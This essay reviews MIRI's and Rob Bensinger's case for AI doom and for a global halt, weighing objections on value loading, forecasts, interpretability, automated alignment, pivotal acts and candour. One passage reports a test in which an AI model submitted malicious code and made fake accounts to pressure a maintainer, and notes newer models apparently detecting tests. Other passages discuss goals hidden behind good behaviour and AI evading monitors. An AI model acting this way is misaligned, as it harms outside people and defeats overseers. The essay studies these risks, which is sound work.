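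A more recent survey suggests that people in the field still disagree roughly as much. In February 2026, 59 people at the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent, with a median of 25 per cent and a mean of 34 per cent. One critic complained that the organisers had chosen people partly for their agreement with a particular set of ideas, and estimated that they represented perhaps 30 per cent of thinking about AI safety. Neither survey measures what AI researchers in general believe, but both include people who take the danger very seriously without sharing MIRI's near-certainty.

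### Understanding values and acting on them

The main technical objection to MIRI's argument is that language models seem to have made value loading easier. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, distinguished between three things an AI might have:

- an understanding of what people value
- a way of telling us, openly and reliably, which outcomes are good and which are bad
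- a desire to bring about the good outcomes

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, agreed that MIRI had never expected understanding to be the obstacle. But he argued that MIRI had expected trouble with the other two problems, and that GPT-4 had nearly solved the problem of telling good outcomes from bad, since people could ask it whether an outcome was good and get an answer about as sensible as an ordinary person's.

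He supported this with MIRI's own examples. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the story of Mickey Mouse and the enchanted broom, which floods a room because Mickey told it to fill a cauldron and left out everything else he cared about. Barnett also cited Bensinger's essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. He reads it as a warning about an AI that follows its programmed goal exactly and doesn't care that the programmers meant something else. People often quote the title to mean instead that an AI might understand its instructions and ignore them.

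In a long reply in the comments, Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good with language before it could match people at general science. He said this had changed some of their models of AI, but denied that it made alignment much easier. He was fairly sure that if someone had told Yudkowsky in 2008 that AI would master language years before superintelligence, Yudkowsky would not have thought a major part of the problem was solved.

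At first Bensinger argued mostly against a claim Barnett had explicitly said he wasn't making, that MIRI had expected AI to misunderstand people. After Barnett explained the distinction again, Bensinger said he better understood why it mattered, but he still didn't think MIRI had ever considered such a tool an important part of alignment. In another reply he admitted that MIRI should have been more explicit about inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained system to adopt the goal its developers intend. Barnett therefore seems right about the emphasis of MIRI's older examples, in which the programmers usually write down the wrong goal. But this doesn't refute the premise about value loading, and Barnett himself called inner alignment the hard part and said nobody had solved it.

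One proposal is to build an AI that asks a language model what is good and then does it. The instruction would be very short, however complicated human values are. Bensinger replied that an instruction to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers would be short too. A commenter called this a bad comparison, because a person on the phone is slow and can't take in everything the AI knows, whereas developers could build a language model into the AI's own reasoning. That would address speed and context, but developers would still need a way to give the rest of the system the goal of following the advice.

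Bensinger also made Yudkowsky's point that training corrects false beliefs more readily than bad goals. Reality "bites back", as he put it, when an AI misunderstands biochemistry or economics, but not when it cares too little about people. The commenter 1a3orn objected that developers decide what training punishes, so if half of the training examples reward good conduct, training penalizes bad preferences as much as false beliefs.

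To answer this, Bensinger imagined developers who want an AI to maximize the amount of diamond in the universe. Suppose the AI instead acquires the goal of calculating digits of pi, and believes that producing diamonds for its makers is the best way to achieve it. It will behave exactly like an AI whose goal is to maximize diamond, so training has nothing to correct. 1a3orn was not persuaded, arguing that training gives increasingly detailed feedback and that an AI will not become a coherent schemer unless training rewards that kind of coherence. The diamond example shows that good behaviour can hide a bad goal, but the premise depends on how likely training is to produce such a goal, which the example doesn't establish.

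Another commenter suggested a useful way to put that question: once an AI has a detailed model of the world, how much extra information does it take to specify a goal in terms of that model? Human values might take a great deal of information to describe from nothing, but very little to pick out in a model that already contains them. Other goals also become easy to pick out, including "do whatever the people grading you will approve of". Suppose, purely as an illustration, that pointing to human values takes 30 bits and pointing to the graders' approval takes 25. If each extra bit halves the chance that training produces a goal, as it halves a program's probability under Solomonoff's prior, then training will favour approval by 2⁵, or 32 to 1, unless some of the training examples reward the two goals differently. Nobody knows the real figures, but both sides could be partly right, because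 language models may have made human values much easier to specify without making them the goal that training produces.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* offers a further reason for hope. Language models learn what people mean by helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty very early in their development, because they train on so much human writing. The essay acknowledges that understanding these ideas is different from being motivated by them, but it may be easier to train a system to be honest if it has a concept of honesty before it has firm goals of its own. Quintin Pope made a similar argument about human habits of thought in his dispute with Bensinger over the April post.

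A year later, Barnett put the case more simply. Around 2015, people who worried about AI often imagined a system that would carry out a flawed goal to its logical extreme, but today's language models usually do what their users mean. This is evidence about how the models act, so Bensinger can't dismiss it as showing only that they understand what people mean. Another commenter, Vojta Kovarik, accepted that current models care about our preferences, but thought the real problem was getting powerful AIs to care robustly, so that they keep behaving well in new situations and under much stronger pressure to succeed.

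In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published evidence on this point in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. In a test that July, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. Anthropic, in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), adds that the test ran with internet access and with cyber safeguards turned off, and calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". When researchers replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce how often it attacked. But when they asked it separately about such an attack, it often said it would be harmful.

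This is close to the gap Bensinger described, in a much more capable system than GPT-4. The model could identify the harm, but that knowledge didn't reliably stop it. Barnett had only said that models *usually* do what people intend, so one serious failure doesn't refute him, but it shows why asking a model for moral judgements is a poor test of what it will do. The result also differs from Bensinger's premise, because a model that attacks a software project to complete a task may give too little weight to other people's interests rather than none.

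Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, so developers may be able to close some of the gap. But those models also wrote more often that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore come from detecting the test, and we can't determine how much from the lower attack rate alone.

### The 2023 forecasts in 2026

In April 2023 Bensinger thought STEM-level AGI could well be 5 or 15 years away (2028 or 2038). Since then AI has advanced very quickly in mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that he had found it with Claude, the company's AI. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November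 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him saying he guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

AI is also doing more of the work of building AI. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that, without help, its agents completed about 46 per cent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March.

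AI is probably above Bensinger's threshold in some subjects and below it in others, which his definition doesn't allow for. In mathematics, it has done something that the best human mathematicians had failed to do for more than 160 years. But his threshold covers *all* the hard sciences, including their experimental work, which a proof doesn't test. An agent that fails at about half of the research tasks lasting a few hours also doesn't look like a full replacement for a scientist.

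Bensinger's timeline still looks good. AI in 2026 falls only partly short of the threshold, which makes 2028 a reasonable guess and would be hard to reconcile with a forecast of 50 or 150 years. He deserves only moderate credit, because "5 or 15 years" covers a wide range and he never gave probabilities for the dates in between.

Bensinger's view of what would happen once AI could do science at all has held up less well. He expected it to outperform human scientists "immediately (or very quickly)" and told 1a3orn that the things that make an AI more capable tend to go together, especially at higher levels of difficulty. But AI has proved a famous conjecture while still failing at many ordinary research tasks. In the 2021 conversations that Bensinger published, Christiano expected more gradual progress than Yudkowsky did, with AI transforming the economy before it could take over the world.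 AI has spread slowly through research, with people still supervising it, which is closer to what Christiano expected than to a sudden leap from below human ability to far above it.

On the other hand, going from less than 1 per cent to 26 per cent of a company's research in six months is hardly slow. Bensinger could also reply that his prediction is about what happens after STEM-level AGI, and that STEM-level AGI hasn't arrived. In that case, the prediction hasn't been tested yet. His forecast that humanity will probably destroy itself within five years of inventing the technology is also untested, since those five years may have only just begun or may not have begun.

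### Reading the networks

Bensinger's pessimism also depends on nobody being able to look inside an AI and check what it is trying to do. In a comment on Barnett's post, Yudkowsky said the success of deep learning was a "huge update against alignment success", because such networks are so opaque, and that the central role of language models was only a small update in favour.

Another commenter there called this wrong, citing Nora Belrose's essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. Belrose, an AI researcher, describes neural networks as "white boxes" because developers can read and change every number inside them. No brain scientist has such access to a person. A reply pointed out that developers can see all of a network's numbers and still not know how they produce an answer. Both points are true, but they matter for different tasks. Training needs only access, because it adjusts the numbers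 automatically, but checking whether a system is hiding a plan requires someone who knows what the numbers mean or a tool that can translate them.

Such tools now exist. In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey announced that the team was turning from trying to explain networks fully to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Fully explaining a model had proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text was going better. Anthropic already uses such tools as a basis for monitors on its working systems, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

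This supports Bensinger's view that networks are hard to understand, since one of the leading groups in the field no longer aims to explain them fully in the near term. It also weakens the idea that they are simply opaque. A monitor can be useful without a complete theory of the network. But it becomes unreliable if a capable AI learns to keep dangerous thoughts out of the translations, and Bensinger would want much stronger assurance against that than anyone can now give.

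### Getting AI to do the alignment work

Bensinger has doubted that AI could solve alignment if people can't do so in time. In a comment on Barnett's post, he said that if AI does save the world, it will probably do so through a concrete action, such as building nanotechnology, rather than by helping with alignment or producing only English sentences. He also challenged optimists to explain how good language ability would leave humanity better placed if superintelligence were eight years away.

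One commenter suggested making AI systems "think out loud" in text that people can read. Bensinger agreed this was worth exploring and noted that MIRI had tried something similar in its Visible Thoughts Project. He asked whether that idea and four like it would solve a major part of the problem, and plainly thought they wouldn't. Others in the discussion explained the wider disagreement. Many researchers want to align an AI just capable enough to do alignment research, and then use it to align stronger ones. MIRI thinks success with systems at or below human level is weak evidence about systems far above it.

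Tor Økland Barstad gave the most detailed reply. He proposed that researchers work in many small steps before letting AI-generated plans affect the outside world. They would start with tasks whose answers they can check, such as finding prime numbers, choosing chess moves or predicting the results of past experiments. They would then use AI to build better lie detectors and tools for evaluating arguments and proofs, and rely on those tools for harder questions so that they would not have to trust any single system.

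Claude's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis shows how well people can check an AI's work without having to decide whether the AI is honest. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Bensinger's doubts would look much weaker if alignment research consisted of problems whose solutions a computer could check in this way.

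Most of the alignment problem has not been stated in a form that a proof checker could check. For example, nobody has a formal statement of "this system will not turn on us when it becomes able to". Barstad recognised this difficulty and separated questions that people can test from those they can't, such as whether a plan for building machines follows the spirit of a request. His proposal needs tools that work on the testable questions to keep working on the others. At the February 2026 summit, people in the field still disagreed about whether automated alignment research was a real strategy or amounted to building a superintelligence and hoping for the best.

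## From grim odds to a call for a halt

In September 2021 Yudkowsky spent an afternoon answering questions from anonymous invitees in an online chat. In the transcript, *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he calls the situation "incredibly grim" and says he sees no way out through hard work alone. He thinks the main difficulty is technical. The first group to build AGI might have two years before somebody else builds it, and he doesn't expect anyone to manage in that time to align a system powerful enough to stop the others.

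One invitee asked about scaring the public enough about AGI research to make every project harder. Yudkowsky asked what the point of a delay would be if everyone died at the end of it. He also worried that officials would treat public fear as a reason for their own country to get AGI first. He had written fiction about a world that shut down progress in computing and built powerful machines at a single hidden base, but he said Earth "was never going to go down that route". MIRI now asks governments for something fairly close to that fictional plan. Its strategy has changed much more than its view of the technical problem.

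Bensinger himself wrote in 2022 that humanity's current course had a negligible chance of turning out well, though he thought people could still change course by talking honestly about the problem. In *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* (2023), he says he is looking for "any hope of us surviving at all", but also calls alignment solvable in principle.

### Pivotal acts

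If alignment takes longer than rivals need to catch up, the first group to build AGI has to stop them. This is the reasoning behind a pivotal act. Yudkowsky's usual example was an AGI that burns all the world's GPUs, the chips companies use to train AI. He argued that nothing much gentler would work, because an AGI too weak to be dangerous would also be too weak to stop a competitor from destroying the world a year later.

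Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, accepts that unaligned AGI could cause extinction, and that somebody will probably build it if the world lets every project continue. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he denies that the first successful lab should therefore attack everyone else's hardware. He argues that a lab will probably develop other startling capabilities before it reaches AGI, and can demonstrate them to influential outsiders, who can then help regulate the technology.

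Critch also thinks the plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. A lab that plans to sabotage its rivals has to hire people willing to do that, and those people are likely to distrust outsiders and eventually each other. Rivals who hear about the plan will fear for their property and safety, and will race harder. He would like humanity to have a way to disable hardware in an emergency, but he doesn't want AGI developers to prepare it.

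In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch suggests that several states and companies could each make part of the necessary change. His example is an "AI immune system", which combines a much more secure internet with devices that use electromagnetic pulses to shut down computers running rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked in the comments who would control these devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He had talked about burning all GPUs because he wanted to be frank about how frightening such plans are. He thought Critch's plan sounded less frightening only because it was vague.

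Bensinger liked the idea of a shared process but objected to treating pivotal acts as villainous. He proposed a less destructive act: using AGI to make fast emulations of human brains, then running thousands of copies of their best thinkers. The copies could monitor AGI projects around the world and step in only where necessary. He feared that involving more institutions would slow a careful project just when it had least time, and would make the flaws in its plan harder to see.

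He also pointed out that calling an action "safer" can mean either that the action is less likely to cause harm or that harm is less likely to happen if someone takes it. When American regulators blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the harm that tests could do, but the lack of testing did much more damage.

Bensinger argued that even someone who saw only a 10 per cent chance that humanity would need a pivotal act should not make the idea harder to discuss. One commenter thought 2 to 5 per cent was more realistic. His argument is a good one for open discussion, but most of the harms Critch describes come from labs intending to act, and they would occur whether or not the act turned out to be necessary. Suppose, with invented figures, that preparing for a pivotal act raises the chance of survival by 20 percentage points in the 10 per cent of cases where humanity needs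 one. That adds 2 points overall. If the same preparations make a disastrous race about 2.2 points more likely in the other 90 per cent of cases, the benefit disappears. Bensinger believes that most of humanity's hope depends on a pivotal act, so he can accept much larger risks.

In the same discussion, he said he was a "big fan" of non-adversarial ways to slow the whole field down before anyone builds AGI. An international halt is one such way, and it answers much of Critch's objection because governments would stop the work and no lab would need to plan an attack.

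### The case for speaking plainly

Governments will not halt AI unless they think it is dangerous, and Bensinger believes that many of the people best placed to tell them are keeping quiet. In an earlier post on how slowly good conversations about AGI had spread through machine learning, he wrote that people in the field seldom said what they thought. He blamed this partly on worry about the Overton window, the range of opinions that society treats as respectable. People who adjust what they say to sound normal all understate the danger, so everyone else gets a falsely calm picture.

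*Four mindset disagreements* describes the habits behind this. In a 2022 survey, 48 per cent of researchers who had recently published at two leading machine learning conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI's long-term effects would be extremely bad. Bensinger saw far less concern in their public discussions. He thought researchers were waiting for a clear signal that would make alarm socially acceptable, as people in a smoky room look calm while they wait for someone else to react. Yudkowsky had argued in 2017 that no such signal would come before AGI.

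Bensinger also thinks researchers confuse two kinds of caution, which he illustrates with Yudkowsky's example of a toll bridge. To estimate revenue cautiously, you assume that half as many cars will cross as you expect, but to design the bridge cautiously, you assume that ten times as many will cross, most of them heavy trucks. A researcher who predicts that AI will have modest effects is being cautious in the first way, but society needs the second kind of caution when it decides whether to build the technology. He adds that people treat AGI as an ordinary system and think about extinction in a detached way, as if it belonged in a myth.

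A reader of the post objected that most researchers are not hiding anything but distrust abstract arguments that lack direct evidence, so their survey answers may not reflect settled beliefs. The reader also noted that only about 17 per cent of the people who received the survey answered it. The objection is important for Bensinger's strategy because one person who speaks up may encourage many others if researchers are privately frightened, but if they don't find the argument convincing, greater honesty will reveal that they aren't worried.

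Bensinger wanted companies to be candid too. In 2022 he wrote up a challenge from Yudkowsky and Soares, who asked other AGI developers to publish their alignment plans. They praised OpenAI for publishing its plan, although they disagreed with it.

### What the halt would involve

Bensinger was the main writer of MIRI's *The Problem*, which appeared on the forum LessWrong in 2025. Mitchell Howe made major contributions, and Soares and Yudkowsky reviewed it, so it represents MIRI's views as well as his. *The Problem* compares a superintelligence built with anything like current methods to a suicide bomb that kills its maker along with everyone else. If that is right, no country can win a race to build one.

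MIRI therefore wants an effective worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, with tight controls on the inputs needed to build it. It thinks rules in the United States and a few allied countries would not be enough. The ban would last until researchers can align superintelligence, which *The Problem* suggests could take several generations. MIRI does not expect a well-funded crash programme to solve the problem quickly, because too few experts can tell a sound proposal from a lethal one, and many people have strong incentives to oversell their ideas. Bensinger doesn't want the halt to be permanent, and has said never building AGI would also be a catastrophe.

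MIRI's most urgent request is for an "off switch", meaning the systems that governments would need before they could shut down frontier AI projects or ban them. Governments would:

- identify the organisations involved and track the relevant hardware
- restrict advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored, secure sites
- agree on who can order a shutdown and what happens next

MIRI hopes this will appeal to people who don't expect extinction, since it would also help with smaller emergencies, such as bots spreading false information during an epidemic. But the proposal gives little detail on enforcement and does not explain what other countries should do if one refuses inspections or builds a secret data centre. Yudkowsky put much the same question to Critch in 2022, and MIRI's plan needs to answer it too.

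Support for the off switch is broader than support for a long halt. *Comments on MIRI's The Problem* (2025), on the Bayesian Investor blog, strongly agrees with the off switch but somewhat disagrees with a long halt. Bensinger defended Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism (EA), answered that Bensinger had misunderstood his views, but agreed that it would be "extremely valuable" to have the option to slow AI down later. In June 2026 Anthropic also supported having the option to pause. But governments could have the option and never use it, and MIRI thinks the off switch can save us only if they use it early enough.

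The disagreement over timing depends partly on how long AI stays near human level. *The Problem* says that almost as soon as AI can do something at all, it far surpasses every human at it. Commenters gave counterexamples, including chess, where computers took about forty years to go from playing at a human level to playing far better than people. One defender of the essay admitted that the passage exaggerated and needed rewriting.

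A critic argued that several years with human-level AI would make the danger more obvious and let researchers study real misaligned systems and use the AI for safety work. The critic thought a three-year window would make an AI takeover about a third as likely. A defender of MIRI's approach replied that each hopeful story about this window seemed far-fetched, and that they would probably fail together. Both could support building the off switch now, but they disagree about whether governments should use it before the window opens. A long window strengthens the case for waiting.

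### The 2026 dispute over candour

In spring 2026 someone asked Bensinger on X why he thought EA's effect on AI risk was only about 55 per cent likely to be positive. He said he was highly uncertain but thought the effect was probably good. The 55 per cent is the probability that EA has helped at all, and doesn't measure how much. If, for example, there is a 55 per cent chance that EA has lowered the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point and a 45 per cent chance that EA has raised it by 2, then on average EA has raised the risk by 0.35 points.

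He then listed what he thought EA had done badly. It had been a major early source of money and talent for two of the leading AI companies. He would normally discount this, because others might have filled the gap, but he thought effective altruists had such an unusual mix of views that their replacements might have done less damage. He also accused the movement of spinning its message for strategic reasons. He attributed three attitudes to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and "a cluster of Open-Phil-ish people", meaning people around Open Philanthropy, which now calls itself Coefficient Giving:

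- They take a risk seriously only once current systems demonstrate it, even though they expect AI to become vastly superhuman soon.
- They expect sceptics to prove that alignment is impossible, but expect supporters of an international agreement to prove that one could work.
- They play down their fears to protect their influence, and keep putting off the moment to use it.

Bensinger compared this with engineering, where the burden is on the builder to show that a bridge is safe.

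Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger on AI and effective altruism, replied that this was untrue. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, had put the chance of doom at 50 per cent and said that if everyone thought as he did, they would probably pause AI. Amodei had given a 25 per cent chance that things would go "really, really badly" and had wished for another five to ten years before AGI. Alexander argued that such people don't believe every strategy except a pause is hopeless, which is why they don't say so.

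He also turned the charge against MIRI, which in his view had helped to start the race by introducing DeepMind to its funders and getting people excited about superintelligence. He favoured trying many desperate strategies at once, and thought MIRI and the campaign group PauseAI were sabotaging the others. If MIRI had got its way, he argued, people who cared about safety would have stayed out of the companies, and the race would have continued without them.

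Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety group Redwood Research, thought both posts were badly confused. He said Bensinger hardly knew the Open Philanthropy staff who had worked on AI, had strawmanned them, and should be ashamed. He advised readers to put very little trust in Bensinger's accounts of what other people believe. But he thought the description of risks and evidence fitted Anthropic's leaders reasonably well, and that it was somewhat fair to accuse the company of reversing the burden of proof. He also called Alexander's claim about MIRI starting the race "quite unfair" and said MIRI spent very little effort attacking its allies.

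Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, partly defended Bensinger. He agreed that the post was something of a caricature, but thought it described Anthropic's leaders and, at his best guess, the views of Coefficient Giving's current head. He estimated that more than half of EA's safety workforce, weighted by talent, worked at Anthropic. Another commenter doubted that estimate. Habryka had a stake in the argument because Coefficient Giving had stopped funding his organisation.

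Bensinger apologised to Shlegeris for writing in a "needlessly confusing and sloppy way". He had mixed the current views of a few leaders with habits he saw across the movement, and had included sarcastic criticism in his summaries. He said he had not meant to condemn all of Open Philanthropy's staff, many of whom he considered very reasonable. He wasn't sure how to divide the blame for the culture he disliked, and thought MIRI might deserve some of it.

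Bensinger stood by the main charge. He argued that frightening quotations from interviews prove little, and that the right test is Anthropic's average public statement, weighted by how prominently the company displays it. By that standard, he thought Anthropic sounded like a normal business with everything under control. He pointed out that Amodei had told lawmakers that long-term risks were "abstract and distant" while expecting powerful AI within a few years. Bensinger also called Open Philanthropy's support for OpenAI a disaster, and denied that MIRI had done much to speed up AI.

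Alexander then took back his claim that MIRI had a strategy of undermining effective altruists. He narrowed the complaint to PauseAI, Bensinger and perhaps Yudkowsky, and still saw Amodei as a possible ally.

Shlegeris was right about the original post. Bensinger has long recommended the Ideological Turing Test, but in this post he attributed views to people in words they would never have accepted. He said he did this deliberately, to make the flaws obvious. That may work as satire, but it is a poor way to persuade the people he was describing.

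His prominence test is better because it measures what the public hears. But nobody in the argument carried it out, and even a bad result wouldn't prove that Amodei was hiding his fears. Shlegeris believed that Amodei sincerely puts the risk of catastrophic misalignment below 5 per cent. Alexander thought Amodei also saw a high risk of something like permanent dictatorship, which could account for much of the 25 per cent. If they are right, part of what Bensinger took for evasion was a sincere disagreement about the danger. The complaint about the lawmakers is harder to dismiss, since a risk that might arrive within a few years is not distant, even if it is unlikely.

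A commenter who briefs European policymakers thought both sides were overlooking a simpler problem. They roughly estimated that 88 per cent of the policymakers they dealt with had never discussed the danger, and that only 2 per cent knew enough to have an opinion. If so, the number of people delivering the warning matters more than how they phrase it.

### Whether a ban could work

Alexander also challenged Bensinger's remark that governments are "incredibly trigger-happy about banning things". He doubted that any government had successfully banned something as valuable and as far along as AI. Bensinger conceded that the remark was too glib if it meant a ban would be easy. He had wanted to correct people who dismiss the idea, and thought the record suggested a ban was "hard but maybe doable".

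The precedents for a halt offer limited help. An invitee in the 2021 discussion mentioned the genetic modification of humans, which public hostility has slowed. Yudkowsky replied that the hostility had pushed the work into other countries and blocked good uses along with bad ones. Genetic modification also had no industry behind it comparable to today's AI companies. A country that stopped frontier AI development would give up a great deal of money and what its armed forces would see as a possible military advantage.

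MIRI's answer is that there is no prize to win, because superintelligence would kill whoever built it. A government that believes this has a selfish reason to stop and little reason to cheat. One that puts the risk at 10 per cent might still prefer a halt to a race, but it would be more tempted to continue in secret and would suspect others of doing the same. A halt among governments less pessimistic than MIRI would therefore need stricter inspections.

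As long as frontier AI needs large collections of advanced chips, inspectors can monitor it by looking for them. But better software lets developers do the same work with fewer chips, so tracking hardware would become less effective during a halt that lasted for generations. Governments would probably also have to restrict some research, which is much harder to detect than chips.

Any halt would also need the United States and China to agree. Amodei has said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach, and he prefers to deny China advanced chips. Bensinger accuses him of undermining the chance of an agreement by dismissing it in advance. Amodei had called MIRI's pessimism about alignment a "self-fulfilling belief", and Bensinger thinks the phrase fits pessimism about China better. In 2021, Critch similarly warned Yudkowsky about his pessimism over cooperation between AGI groups,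 and Yudkowsky added the warning to the preface of the published discussion.

*The Problem* warns that a shutdown will become more expensive as the economy comes to depend on AI. Habryka said MIRI never expected an immediate halt and wanted people to spend these years drafting treaties, encouraging talks between the United States and China, and explaining the danger to legislators. That preparation would be useful even if Alexander is right that nothing like this ban has worked before, because a government that becomes frightened later will have little time to invent an inspection system.
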